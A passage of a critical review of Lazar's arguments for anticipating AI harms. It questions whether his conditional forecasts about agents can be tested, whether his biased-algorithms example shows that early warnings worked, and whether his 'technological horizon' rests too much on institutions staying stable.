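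Lazar thinks that such conditional claims don't promote hype, and he sees no general reason why concern about future harms must reduce concern about present ones. These are good replies to the moral objections, and his answer to determinism is also sound, because the forecast explicitly includes institutions. But a claim that something becomes "more likely", without a number or a date, is almost impossible to refute. His claim about agents would be testable if he specified, for instance, what share of agents' work would run on the five largest platforms by 2030.

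Lazar's main example of success has a similar weakness. He says that biased algorithms have done less damage than the research literature might have led people to fear, because researchers warned about them early and proposed remedies. This is plausible, but the same outcome would follow if the researchers had overestimated the danger. Comparing organisations that changed their algorithms after the warnings with similar ones that did not could distinguish the two explanations, but Lazar doesn't offer such a comparison.

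Lazar limits anticipation to what he calls the "technological horizon", the futures that people can reasonably understand from today's technology and institutions. He thinks AI that rapidly transforms almost every part of society probably falls within this horizon, because the same companies are likely to build it in similar ways and society is fairly stable on the whole. The point about society is weaker than the one about technology. If AI changed institutions as quickly as he considers possible, forecasts that assumed stable institutions would soon be out of date, even if they were right about what AI could do.
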